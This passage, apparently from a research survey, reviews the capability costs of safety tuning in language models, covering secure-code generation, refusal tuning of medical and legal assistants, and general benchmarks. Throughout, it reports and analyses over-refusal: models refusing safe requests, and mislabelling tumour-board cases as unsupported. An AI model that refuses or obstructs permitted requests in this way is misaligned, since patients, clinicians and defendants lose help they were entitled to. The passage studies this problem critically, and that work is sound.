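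### Errors in the scanners and the tests

All these measures depend on the scanner. Dai and colleagues checked by hand a sample of programs that Mistral generated after tuning with SVEN. Their table covers 21 programs with a flaw and 21 without.

| Scanner | Flawed programs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
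| Qwen2.5-72B (language model) | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (language model) | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 flaws, and Llama flagged every program, secure or not. Dai and colleagues counted a program as secure in their joint scores only if CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer all passed it. Requiring all three catches more flaws than using CodeQL alone but adds false alarms. Later studies still rely heavily on CodeQL, so the rates of secure code they report are probably too high.

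Tests can be wrong too. One of Huang and colleagues' tasks is to write a web page that says hello to a user. The original model's program greets the user safely but fails because the test requires the greeting to be inside HTML paragraph tags. A model can therefore lose points on pass@1 for a difference that users would hardly notice.

### Large and small costs in 2026

Model editing directly changes a small part of a model's parameters, with little or no ordinary training. Sun and colleagues edited six models using 710 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. One editing method, DINM, finds and adjusts the neurons most relevant to the flaws. Another, UltraEdit, calculates the change in a single pass. They compared these methods with CoSec, which uses a second model, trained on secure code, to shift the main model's token probabilities during decoding.

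The table gives results at a low sampling temperature, where the model mostly chooses likely tokens.

| Model | Method | Secure rate | pass@1 on HumanEval | Tax on pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 68.6 | 38.1 | – |
| | DINM | 81.2 | 24.0 | 14.1 |
| | UltraEdit | 71.9 | 38.9 | −0.8 |
| | CoSec | 73.0 | 35.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | None | 77.8 | 46.7 | – |
| | DINM | 82.0 | 44.3 | 2.4 |
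| | UltraEdit | 81.0 | 31.1 | 15.6 |
| | CoSec | 77.8 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

DINM reduced Llama's performance a lot and DeepSeek's only a little, while UltraEdit did the opposite. The loss measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the loss on another. Methods that act during decoding don't always cause a smaller loss, since CoSec lowered DeepSeek's score by 7.9 points without improving security.

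To repair the damage, Sun and colleagues trained the UltraEdit models on general programming examples, with a penalty for changing the edited parameters. This method, SafeEdit, raised Llama's pass@1 to 45.7%, well above the original model's. But training on programming examples can improve any model, so interpreting this gain requires a neutral control, the original Llama given the same training. Pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the strongest model at the start, still fell from 82.7% to 74.1%. When the team scored the same programs for both security and function, SafeEdit raised SecurePass@1 in all eight models they tried, with Llama's rising from 45.9% to 52.9%.

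Huang and colleagues' method, DeepGuard, came much closer to preserving function. Its training raises the probability of secure code, teaches a small scorer to tell secure code from vulnerable code, and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original. During decoding, DeepGuard adds a fixed bias to each token's score, based on how often the token appeared in secure and vulnerable examples. The bias is stronger when the scorer rates the prompt as riskier.

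| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | SecurePass@1 before | SecurePass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 91.0 | 86.7 | 69.6 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 80.9 | 83.2 | 61.9 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 81.7 | 81.1 | 57.0 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 91.4 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 70.4 |
| Seed-Coder 8B | 84.9 | 86.6 | 61.8 | 80.7 |

After tuning, the change in pass@1 ranges from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 2.2, and SecurePass@1 rises for every model. The test has only 18 scenarios, though the models wrote 100 programs for each.

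Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to measure each one's effect on Seed-Coder. Removing the KL penalty raised the secure rate from 93.2% to 98.8%, which would look like an improvement to a developer who measured only that rate. But it also lowered pass@1 from 86.6% to 74.1% and SecurePass@1 from 80.7% to 73.0%.

Without the decoding bias, SecurePass@1 was 61.5%, almost the same as the original model's. Tuning the parameters barely lowered this model's pass@1, but by itself it also added almost no security. It mainly produced the scorer and the token statistics that the bias uses.

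The bias has a cost on ordinary programming tasks. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval.

| Model | Original | Tuned, bias off | Tuned, bias on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 52.4 | 62.4 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 34.8 | 29.4 | 24.5 |
| Seed-Coder 8B | 77.4 | 79.6 | 72.1 |

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the bias and note that developers can switch it off. The bias does cause most of the harm for Seed-Coder, although switching it off would also remove the security gain. For the small DeepSeek model, however, the tuning itself accounts for 5.4 of the 10.3 points lost.

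The drawbacks of tuning can also vary by programming language. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model on secure programs. The table averages their results over the four models and weights the reduction in flaws by severity.

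| Language | Reduction in flaws | Tests passed before | Tests passed after | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 87% | 91.8% | 90.1% | 1.8 |
| Java | 75% | 89.7% | 94.3% | −4.7 |
| JavaScript | 70% | 94.8% | 85.2% | 9.6 |
| Go | 88% | 85.8% | 71.2% | 14.7 |

Security improved almost equally in Python and Go, but functionality fell eight times as much in Go. Deleted code might explain some of the loss in Go, but Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues report security and functionality separately, so it is unclear from their figures whether the newly secure programs are the ones that stopped working. The security gains may be smaller on new tasks, because the 54 training examples for each language covered the same ten scenarios as the test.

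Developers can also try to improve security without changing the model. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to predict which kinds of flaw a request might lead to, finds real examples of how programmers fixed such flaws, and adds those examples to the prompt. This raised SecurePass@1 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from 64.7% to 77.5%. Like MinTox in translation, SEEK is a useful baseline for judging a tuned model, although it adds work to each request.

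### Joint scoring for tasks without tests

Summaries have no unit tests, but an evaluator can measure task success by checking each summary against a list of facts, such as the list for the angry email to the delivery company. The evaluator can also check for harm, then sort the summaries into the same four groups as the programs. The counterpart of SecurePass@1 is the share of summaries that pass both checks. The softened summary would pass the check for harm but fail the check for facts, just as an empty function passes the scanner but fails its tests.

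Harm has to be defined more carefully for text than for code. A program can usually be both secure and functional, so the two checks don't conflict. But if an evaluator counts any mention of violence as harmful, no accurate summary of the angry email can pass the harm check. So, as in the rule for translators, the evaluator has to judge whether the summary adds abuse or danger that the email does not contain.

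The test inputs also have to give the model a chance to fail, which HumanEval's simple problems and DialogSum's mild dialogues rarely do. When the joint score falls, evaluators should read the failed outputs and count how many had each cause, as Dai and colleagues did.

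## Medical and legal assistants tuned to refuse harmful requests

Medical and legal assistants receive some requests that they should refuse, such as requests for help faking symptoms to obtain opioids or hiding assets from a court, whereas a refusal from a summariser or translator is usually a fault. Developers tune medical and legal assistants to refuse harmful requests, and the main drawback is that the assistants also refuse some acceptable questions.

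### How evaluators measure over-refusal

The basic tool is a set of matched prompts, where each safe request is worded like an unsafe one but has a different purpose. For example, the safe request "How can I get copies of my father's medical records with his consent?" might be paired with the unsafe request "How can I get copies of my neighbour's medical records without her knowing?" A model that relies on the words "medical records" will treat both the same way. XSTest, a widely used set of this kind, has 250 safe prompts.

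Evaluators need both halves of each pair. Here are invented results for 100 pairs.

| Assistant | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Before tuning | 60 | 4 | 58 |
| After tuning | 92 | 20 | 74 |

The share of safe requests answered falls from 96% to 80%, an alignment tax of 16 percentage points. The last column is a joint score, like SecurePass@1 for code, and it rises because the model now refuses many more unsafe requests.

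A person or a program then has to decide which answers are refusals. The simplest classifiers search for phrases such as "I can't". *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that such a classifier would get wrong. A user wanted a blog post casting doubt on prescription drugs for blood sugar, and the model replied that it couldn't write the post, then gave tips for writing one. The classifier can just as easily miss a refusal such as "Many things affect blood sugar, so speak to your doctor", which doesn't answer the question but contains no refusal phrase.

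A finer scheme has three labels: Accept for a direct answer, Caution for a guarded answer, and Refuse. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini assign these labels, and on 200 answers its labels agreed well with their own (an alpha of 0.81).

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1 on refusal adequacy (whether it actually withheld dangerous help) and safe helpfulness (whether it offered a safe alternative). Each model's two average grades differed by less than three percentage points, so safe helpfulness may have measured little that refusal adequacy did not. Because every query was high-risk, these results can't reveal over-refusal. Measuring that would also require grading answers to safe questions.

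### Repeated tuning with KTO and DPO

Training a model for medicine can weaken its refusals. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of Li and colleagues' queries, while UltraMedical, a medical version of the same model, did so for 61.2%. The rate for another medical version was 4.8%, so an increase as large as UltraMedical's is avoidable, but a developer may well need to add harmlessness tuning after the medical training.

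Nghiem and colleagues repeated this tuning in cycles. They used CARES, a set of over 18,000 synthetic medical prompts at four levels of harm, about a fifth of them harmless. Each cycle had five steps:

1. The model answers about 8,200 training prompts.
2. A judge labels each answer Accept, Caution or Refuse.
3. A program compares the label with the prompt's level of harm and marks the answer good or bad.
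4. The model trains on these results with KTO, and a copy of the new version then trains further with DPO.
5. The version that does better on 1,000 other prompts starts the next cycle.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of DPO's pairs. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point. If *h*(*y*) is again the log of how much the model has raised the probability of an answer since tuning began, the loss for one answer is

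$$1-\sigma\big(\beta[h(y)-z]\big)\ \text{if good},\qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta[z-h(y)]\big)\ \text{if bad}$$

The reference point *z* is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model and its starting version. At the start of training, *h* and *z are both zero and the loss is 0.5. Training lowers the loss by raising good answers above the reference point and pushing bad ones below it. Developers can weight good and bad answers differently.

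To make preference pairs for DPO, the researchers had the untuned model write the missing response in each pair, such as a needless refusal to contrast with a good answer. They discarded responses that the judge marked as not matching the instruction.

Under their Safety Score, a model earns 1 point for answering a harmless prompt directly and 0 for any other response. On a severely harmful prompt, it earns 1 point only for refusing, and on milder ones it earns full or half credit for caution. They measured over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts that received caution or a refusal, so a full answer with a sensible warning can count as a failure. They did not test whether the answers were medically correct.

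In the first experiment, each model judged its own answers during training. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the version chosen in each cycle. Meditron is a medical model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Measure | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safety Score | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| | Over-refusal | 19% | 11% | 7% | 12% | 22% |
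| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety Score | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| | Over-refusal | 19% | 19% | 17% | 25% | 28% |
| Meditron 8B | Safety Score | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| | Over-refusal | 81% | 78% | 55% | 57% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | Safety Score | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| | Over-refusal | 17% | 14% | 17% | 22% | 18% |

Llama 3B gained the most from repeated cycles, but its over-refusal rate tripled between the third and fifth cycles. Each rate comes from about 215 harmless prompts and has a standard error of two to three percentage points, so the rise is too large to be chance.

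Meditron changed most in the first cycle. On a separate test set, one round of DPO raised its Safety Score from 0.57 to 0.81, the largest gain in the study, but also raised its over-refusal rate from 17% to 79%. The Safety Score reflects little of this increase in over-refusal because about 78% of the test prompts count as harmful, so a model that refused every request would score 0.78. The researchers chose between versions using a combined measure, 0.6 times the Safety Score plus 0.4 times the share of harmless prompts answered directly. Meditron's score on that measure fell from 0.67 to 0.57 after the same round.

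The judge used in training also affects the result. When the untuned Llama 3B judged Meditron's answers instead, Meditron finished the fifth cycle with a Safety Score of 0.70 and over-refusal of 21%. The DPO version from that cycle scored 0.76 but had over-refusal of 53%. The procedure would have chosen the DPO version if the weight on safety had been 0.8 instead of 0.6, so a developer who sets that weight is also deciding how many patients the model may turn away.

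Some of the refusals scored as safe may be over-refusals. One CARES prompt asks how to encourage patients to consider additional treatments "in a way that aligns with their best interests". The prompt is labeled mildly harmful, so a direct answer scores zero, although a doctor could have good reason to ask.

### Training from a written policy

SFT on safe examples can damage other abilities because the model learns to imitate another writer's answers. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training directly from a written safety policy. A strong model wrote requests that would break the policy, and the researchers kept those where seeing the policy most changed the behaviour of the model being trained. That model then answered the requests without seeing the policy, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of a copy that could see it. Because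 both the answers and the target come from versions of the same model, unrelated abilities should be less likely to change.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. The first three rows come from versions tuned for medicine or finance, and the last from a version tuned for general safety. The SFT version was trained on safe answers written by a model.

| Test | Before | SFT | PolicyAlign | Tax of SFT | Tax of PolicyAlign |
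|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 58.92 | 45.95 | 57.27 | 12.97 | 1.65 |
| FinanceBench (financial questions) | 42.00 | 35.33 | 42.00 | 6.67 | 0.00 |
| Safe financial requests answered | 99.94 | 85.63 | 99.32 | 14.31 | 0.62 |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 94.4 | 81.6 | 88.8 | 12.8 | 5.6 |

PolicyAlign kept far more domain ability than SFT and also made answers safer. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average harm rating fell from 4.29 to 2.21 on one set of financial requests and from 3.94 to 2.08 on the matching legal set. The legal version answered 98.5% of safe requests and scored 42% on LEXam, a law exam. Wu and colleagues report that it avoided the loss of legal ability that SFT caused.

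Two of the SFT losses need checking. The MedQA score of 45.95 has the same digits as that model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, so it may be a copying error. The FinanceBench scores are consistent with a 150-question test. If that is the test's size, the model answered ten fewer questions correctly after SFT, which could be partly due to chance.

PolicyAlign's weakest result is in the last row, where it refused or evaded 14 more safe prompts than the original model. Simply putting the policy in the prompt caused more refusals and evasions, lowering the share of safe prompts answered to 85.2%. For Llama 3.2 3B, that share fell from 92.0% to 68.8% with the policy in the prompt and to 90.0% with PolicyAlign.

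### Rejecting requests with a false premise

Some harmful requests come from people who have made an honest mistake. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write letters telling people to switch between the brand-name and generic versions of a drug because one had new side effects, even though both versions are the same drug. The models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so they had reason to question the request, yet three GPT models wrote the letter for all 50 drugs.

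The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 such requests, each paired with a clear rejection. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, the rejection rate rose from 12% to 100% for GPT-4o mini and from 30% to 99% for Llama.

To check for over-refusal, Chen and colleagues wrote 20 valid requests, ten of them based on real drug recalls. After tuning, GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. They conclude that the tuning did not cause over-rejection, partly because the models always explained their refusals. That reading is generous, because the tuned models rejected more requests than the originals, and an explanation doesn't give a hospital the recall notice it needs. With only 20 requests, the true refusal rate could be from about 11% to 47% for GPT-4o mini and from 22% to 61% for Llama. Some of those refusals may have occurred before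 tuning too, so the increase due to tuning is probably smaller than the full refusal rate.

The same models did almost as well after tuning on ten benchmarks, including the US medical licensing exams. Testing with those exams would therefore have missed the loss in performance caused by the tuning.

Prompting alone worked well for the stronger models. When the prompt allowed GPT-4o to reject the request and told it to recall the facts about the drug first, it rejected 94% of the false requests, up from none. Llama 3 8B also rejected more requests with this prompt, but usually didn't give the right reason.

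### A gain in factual consistency

Harmlessness tuning can also coincide with better answers. *Empathy by Design* (Umucu, Solis and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train three models to help people who care for relatives with conditions such as dementia. For each of 1,000 questions, a language model wrote two answers. The preferred answer was short, simple and friendly, and did not prescribe medicine or supplements. The rejected answer was longer, technical and rude, and prescribed them. This training discourages unsupervised prescribing, which is a real danger, without teaching the model to refuse.

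The researchers then compared the models' answers to 500 other questions with reference answers, using an LLM judge and an entailment model.

| Model | Judge: before | Judge: after | Entailment: before | Entailment: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 | 0.782 | 0.801 | 0.844 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.522 | 0.720 | 0.782 | 0.821 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.793 | 0.874 |

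The tax is negative in every case. But the preferred answers were about half as long as the rejected ones, and brevity alone can raise consistency scores, as it did for summaries. The instructions asked for accurate terms in both answers, so the pairs did not directly reward accuracy. A language model also wrote the test questions, and no clinician or caregiver rated the results. Umucu and colleagues warn that simple, reassuring answers may lose medical precision.

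### Illicit requests under Chinese and US law

The evidence on legal assistants is mostly about harm. In *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 5,747 requests from Chinese and US court judgments. Each request combines a first-person account of a real case with a question that reveals an unlawful purpose, such as finding tools for a crime or inventing an excuse after it. An LLM judge checked whether each answer withheld help (safety), warned the user and suggested something lawful (responsibility), and identified the right legal risk (credibility).

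Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the models tested, mainly because it gave brief refusals. On the Chinese requests, its safety rate was almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's (82.7% and 82.2%), but its responsibility rate was only 0.7%, compared with Gemini's 82.9%. In a separate user study, people found answers with warnings and lawful alternatives less frustrating and more trustworthy than answers without them.

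These results also cast doubt on the safe helpfulness grades for medical queries, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.2%. The two sets of requests differ, but if the model answered the medical queries with equally bare refusals, its grade reflected refusal more than help.

Wang and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or direct preference optimization (DPO) to tune Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on six publicly available safety datasets, mixed with general preference data. Llama became significantly less safe in every setting, and Qwen3 showed no consistent gain in safety. Llama's responsibility and credibility scores improved but stayed below 60% and 10%, respectively.

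The researchers blame the narrow range of existing safety data. They found similar gaps in safety benchmarks, two of which cover only 30 of the 79 categories of US offence in the researchers' own test. The general data may be another cause, because its full, helpful answers could have taught Llama to replace short refusals with longer replies that sometimes helped the criminal. Training on the general data alone would distinguish between these explanations.

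The study doesn't measure over-refusal or the quality of legal work, because every request in it is unlawful. A developer could adapt its method to do so by keeping the account of the case and changing the question. For example, a man accused of smuggling rice could ask what sentence he faces instead of how to mislead the police. A legal assistant that refuses both questions is no use to a defendant or a defence lawyer.

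### Too much caution in classification tasks

Some assistants sort cases into categories and have no opportunity to refuse. Excessive caution then appears as wrong labels. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, studied this in molecular tumour boards, groups of specialists who match cancer treatments to the genetic changes in a tumour. They wrote 500 synthetic lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment and one of four correct labels:

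- **Supported:** the treatment suits the tumour and the patient.
- **Partially supported:** the treatment suits the tumour, but a doctor must first consider something about the patient, such as frailty.
- **Unsupported:** the evidence does not support the treatment for this tumour.
- **Insufficient information:** the record lacks something essential.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were each tested with four prompting methods. The eight combinations of model and method mislabelled between 83% and 100% of the 60 partially supported cases, even though the prompts defined the label.

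Ashrafi and colleagues call this over-refusal, but their measure counts errors in both directions. GPT-4o with a checklist prompt wrongly labelled 29 of the 60 cases unsupported, which is too strict, and the other 31 supported, which is too lenient. The first error could deny a patient a suitable drug, and the second could give a patient a drug they are too frail for. Evaluators have to count the two errors separately to see that the model did not lean towards caution overall.

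The study's weighted safety score also rewards strict labels. A system that called every case unsupported would score at least 80 out of 100, although only 36% of its labels would be right. One GPT-4o method scored 90.9 with an accuracy of 55.4%.

The researchers' own system uses fixed rules instead of a language model. It correctly labelled 93% of the partially supported cases and 91.2% of all cases, but its rules and the correct labels share a design. When the researchers removed its evidence on five genetic profiles, its accuracy on the affected cases fell to 47.9%, because it moved supported treatments into "insufficient information". Its safety score on those cases was still 91.7.

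None of these models had extra harmlessness tuning, so the results don't measure an alignment tax. But a developer could run such a test before and after tuning and compare how often the model replaces each correct label with a stricter or more lenient one.

### Expert rubrics and why exam scores are not enough

A refusal rate doesn't measure the quality of the answers a model does give. To grade those, experts can write a rubric for each question, listing what a good answer should and should not contain. A rubric works like the fact lists for summaries, but its items come from professional judgement instead of a source text. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses physicians' judgements to grade medical conversations.

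Suppose a parent writes: "My two-year-old swallowed some of my iron tablets an hour ago. She seems fine. What should I do?" An invented rubric might be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says to contact a poison centre or emergency service now, even if she seems well | +5 |
| Says to keep the packet and work out how many tablets are missing | +3 |
| Warns against making her vomit | +2 |
| Suggests waiting for symptoms | −5 |

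The score is the points earned divided by the ten positive points available.

| Answer | Refusal? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't give medical advice." | Yes | 0% |
| "Iron can be harmful. See a doctor if she becomes unwell." | No | −50% |
| "Call a poison centre now, even though she seems well. Keep the packet and count the missing tablets." | No | 80% |

The second answer would pass a refusal test, but it is the most dangerous of the three because the parent may wait. If tuning replaced the third answer with the second, a refusal classifier would detect no loss, but the rubric score on this question would fall by 130 percentage points.

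Exam scores would not show the change either. On a multiple-choice question about the same emergency, a model could correctly choose deferoxamine as the drug for severe iron poisoning, whichever of the three answers it gave the parent. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and a short list of options, and they seldom look like requests a model should refuse. A patient may leave out an important fact, ask the wrong question or be too frightened to follow a technical reply. Umucu and colleagues cite a study in which language models were right in only 31% of open-ended scenarios that imitated self-diagnosis.

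Usefulness also depends on who is asking. The carers' assistant was right to avoid prescribing, but a hospital doctor who asks for the usual dose of a drug needs a figure. A developer therefore needs separate questions and rubrics for patients and clinicians, written with people who know how each group will use the answers.

Experts do not always agree on how much caution is right. Two oncologists labelled 50 of the tumour-board cases. One matched the reference label every time, and the other matched it 34 times. In seven of the 16 disagreements, the first said the record was missing essential information and the second thought the genetic evidence was enough. If only one of them had written the rubric, that person's threshold for sufficient evidence would have decided whether a tuned model looked careful or obstructive. At least two experts should write each rubric independently, and the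 developer should report results on disputed criteria separately.

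## What general benchmarks report, and whether it carries over to one task

Most published measurements of the alignment tax come from general benchmarks, such as exam questions, mathematics problems and reading tests, and most concern general assistants. A developer can look up these figures in an afternoon, but measuring the loss on a specific task requires fact lists, human labels or expert rubrics. The published figures can replace that measurement only if a model that loses points on a benchmark also gets worse at the task by a predictable amount.

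### Reported taxes from 2021 to 2026

Early results suggested that large models lose less performance than small ones. Askell and colleagues found that their sample conversations made small models worse at programming but improved the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word, the conversations slightly lowered scores at every size, but changing the test's format altered scores far more. In 2022 Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used reinforcement learning to make models helpful and harmless. The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes their conclusion that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters became less capable and larger ones became more capable.

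In InstructGPT's translation results, by contrast, the loss grew with model size. When Ouyang and colleagues used PPO without mixing in pretraining text, French-to-English BLEU fell below the SFT model's score by 5.7 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 8.0 at 6 billion and 12.7 at 175 billion, which left the largest model translating worse than the middle one.

Recent results range from severe losses to gains. *Safety Tax* tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, a sample of SafeChain, had long reasoning before each safe answer. Sun and colleagues, studying continual learning, tuned two chat models on 10,000 safety examples. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) used DPO while temporarily switching off the neurons most responsible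 for refusals. In four models, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common misconceptions, rose by 9 to 14 points, while the other ability scores changed by less than 4.

The table gives each tax in points, and negative values are gains. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Study | Model | Tuning | Baseline | Measure | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
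| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 175B | PPO | SFT model | French-to-English BLEU | 12.74 |
| | | PPO with pretraining text | SFT model | French-to-English BLEU | 2.62 |
| Bekbayev and colleagues | LLaMA 2 7B | SFT on chat data with refusals | Same data without refusals | MMLU | 3.68 |
| *Safety Tax* | s1.1 32B | SFT on DirectRefusal | Reasoning model | Average of three reasoning tests | 30.91 |
| | | SFT on SafeChain | Reasoning model | Average of three reasoning tests | 7.09 |
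| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | SFT, then DPO | Released chat model | MMLU | 2.07 |
| | | SFT, then DPO | Released chat model | IFEval | 24.03 |
| | | The same, with constrained gradients | Released chat model | IFEval | 9.61 |
| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko | Llama 3 8B | DPO with neurons switched off | Released chat model | MMLU | 0.37 |
| | | DPO with neurons switched off | Released chat model | TruthfulQA | −14.26 |

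DirectRefusal cut s1.1's harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average reasoning score fell from 63.4 to 32.5. The ordinary chat model that s1.1 was built from scored 40.8, so the tuning erased the whole gain from reasoning training. SafeChain cut harmful answers to 30.8% and lowered the average reasoning score by 7.09 points. Nearly half of that drop comes from a mathematics competition with 30 problems, on which the model solved nine instead of twelve.

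The loss from SafeChain also varied between models. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the DeepSeek model's score fell by 1 point and a third model, LIMO, fell by 8. LIMO was no safer afterwards, as 30.5% of its answers were harmful, compared with 29.5% before. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek lost little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers. All of these models were trained on safety examples alone, with five passes through the data. Bianchi and colleagues found no significant loss when safety examples made up about 3% of the training data, so the losses in *Safety Tax* are probably near the upper end of what a careful developer would see.

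Summary figures can mislead even when every score in them is correct. Sun and colleagues report an "average gain", the mean percentage change over four safety tests and six ability tests. For Qwen2.5 7B after SFT it is 33.9%. One safety test, on which the score rose from 16.0 to 64.2, contributes 30.1 of the 33.9 points. Constraining the gradients raises the average gain to 39.1%, but a change in accuracy from 0.79% to 3.61% on a set of factual questions more than accounts for the increase. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

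### Why abilities decline

The most common explanation is forgetting. A model uses the same parameters for many abilities, and a set of refusals contains no translations, so nothing in the training corrects an update that makes translation worse. Two of InstructGPT's results fit this explanation. Mixing pretraining text into the training reversed most of the drop in BLEU, and when Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its reading scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below. Sun and colleagues also favour this explanation but do not claim that it covers every loss.

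A second possible cause lies in the reward. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models, some on preferences for helpful answers, some on preferences for harmless ones and some on both. They then measured how many correct choices survived in the mixed models:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{|C_{\text{mixed}}\cap(C_{\text{helpful}}\cup C_{\text{harmless}})|}{|C_{\text{helpful}}\cup C_{\text{harmless}}|}$$

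Each *C* is the set of comparisons that a model judged correctly. The numerator counts the comparisons that the mixed model and at least one of the other models both judged correctly. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was 0.96 for one set of ordinary instructions, but 0.40 for factual accuracy and 0.24 for a set in which the worse answer only looked helpful.

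A model can have low retention without having lost a skill. On that last set, the harmless models chose correctly 74% of the time, the helpful models 23% and the mixed models 21%. The mixed models mostly made the same choices as the helpful ones. Because one of the two specialists was usually right, a model that copied the less accurate one would have low retention even if it kept everything that specialist could do.

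The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Nearly half of the neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova linked to helpfulness were also linked to harmlessness. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model shifted its judgements in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpful or a harmless model. The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero even when they chose correctly, which would give PPO a weaker signal. Tanwar and Atanasova did not train an assistant with these rewards, so the effect on its abilities is unknown.

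The third cause is a change in the length or style of answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) used PPO with several simple rewards for helpfulness. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers over a fixed set of other answers, and scored the model with ROUGE-L on a large collection of language tasks.

| Reward | Answers preferred | ROUGE-L on language tasks |
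|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Length alone | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| A learned reward model with 34 billion parameters | 44.0% | 17.3 |
| Length and relevance for open questions, closeness to a reference for closed ones | 37.2% | 34.9 |

The learned reward nearly doubled the preference score but halved the task score. The last reward avoided this drop by treating questions with a fixed answer differently from other questions. When Kim and Seo assigned questions to the two types at random, the task score fell to 28.4.

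Some of this loss comes from the metric. If the reference is one word and the model gives a correct 20-word sentence containing it, ROUGE-L is 2 × 1 / (20 + 1), or about 0.10. That answer is fine from a chatbot, but it is a failure when the output goes to a program that expects one label. Harmlessness tuning can change style in the same way. DirectRefusal's fixed, short reasoning may have taught the models to end their reasoning too early on mathematics problems as well.

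### Remedies and what they leave

Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the PPO updates, which recovered 10.1 of the 12.7 lost BLEU points and roughly doubled the training time. The final model still scored 12.3 points below GPT-3 on DROP, the test of reading and arithmetic, but it had lost 11.7 of those points during SFT, before PPO began.

The choice of data to mix in matters a lot. Sun and colleagues added 10,000 general chat examples to Qwen's safety data. Compared with SFT on the safety data alone, this lowered IFEval from 57.3 to 53.4 and GPQA from 34.2 to 23.6, and made the model much less safe. Qwen did not learn these abilities from general chat data. For a summariser, its original training dialogues are the obvious data to mix in.

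Another remedy averages the parameters of the models before and after tuning:

$$\theta=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+a\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Here *a* sets how much of the tuning to keep. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, reports that Lin and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), found that averaging worked best of the remedies they compared. Using a different *a* for different layers improved it further. Young's own analysis predicts that simple averaging gives up safety and recovers ability in about equal proportion. Sun and colleagues' results for Qwen roughly fit this prediction. The averaged model kept 48% of the safety gain on a test of harmful requests, along with 37% of the loss on IFEval and 46% of the loss on AdvGLUE, a test with deliberately altered inputs. Averaging needs no further training, but it mostly moves the model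 back towards its state before the tuning.

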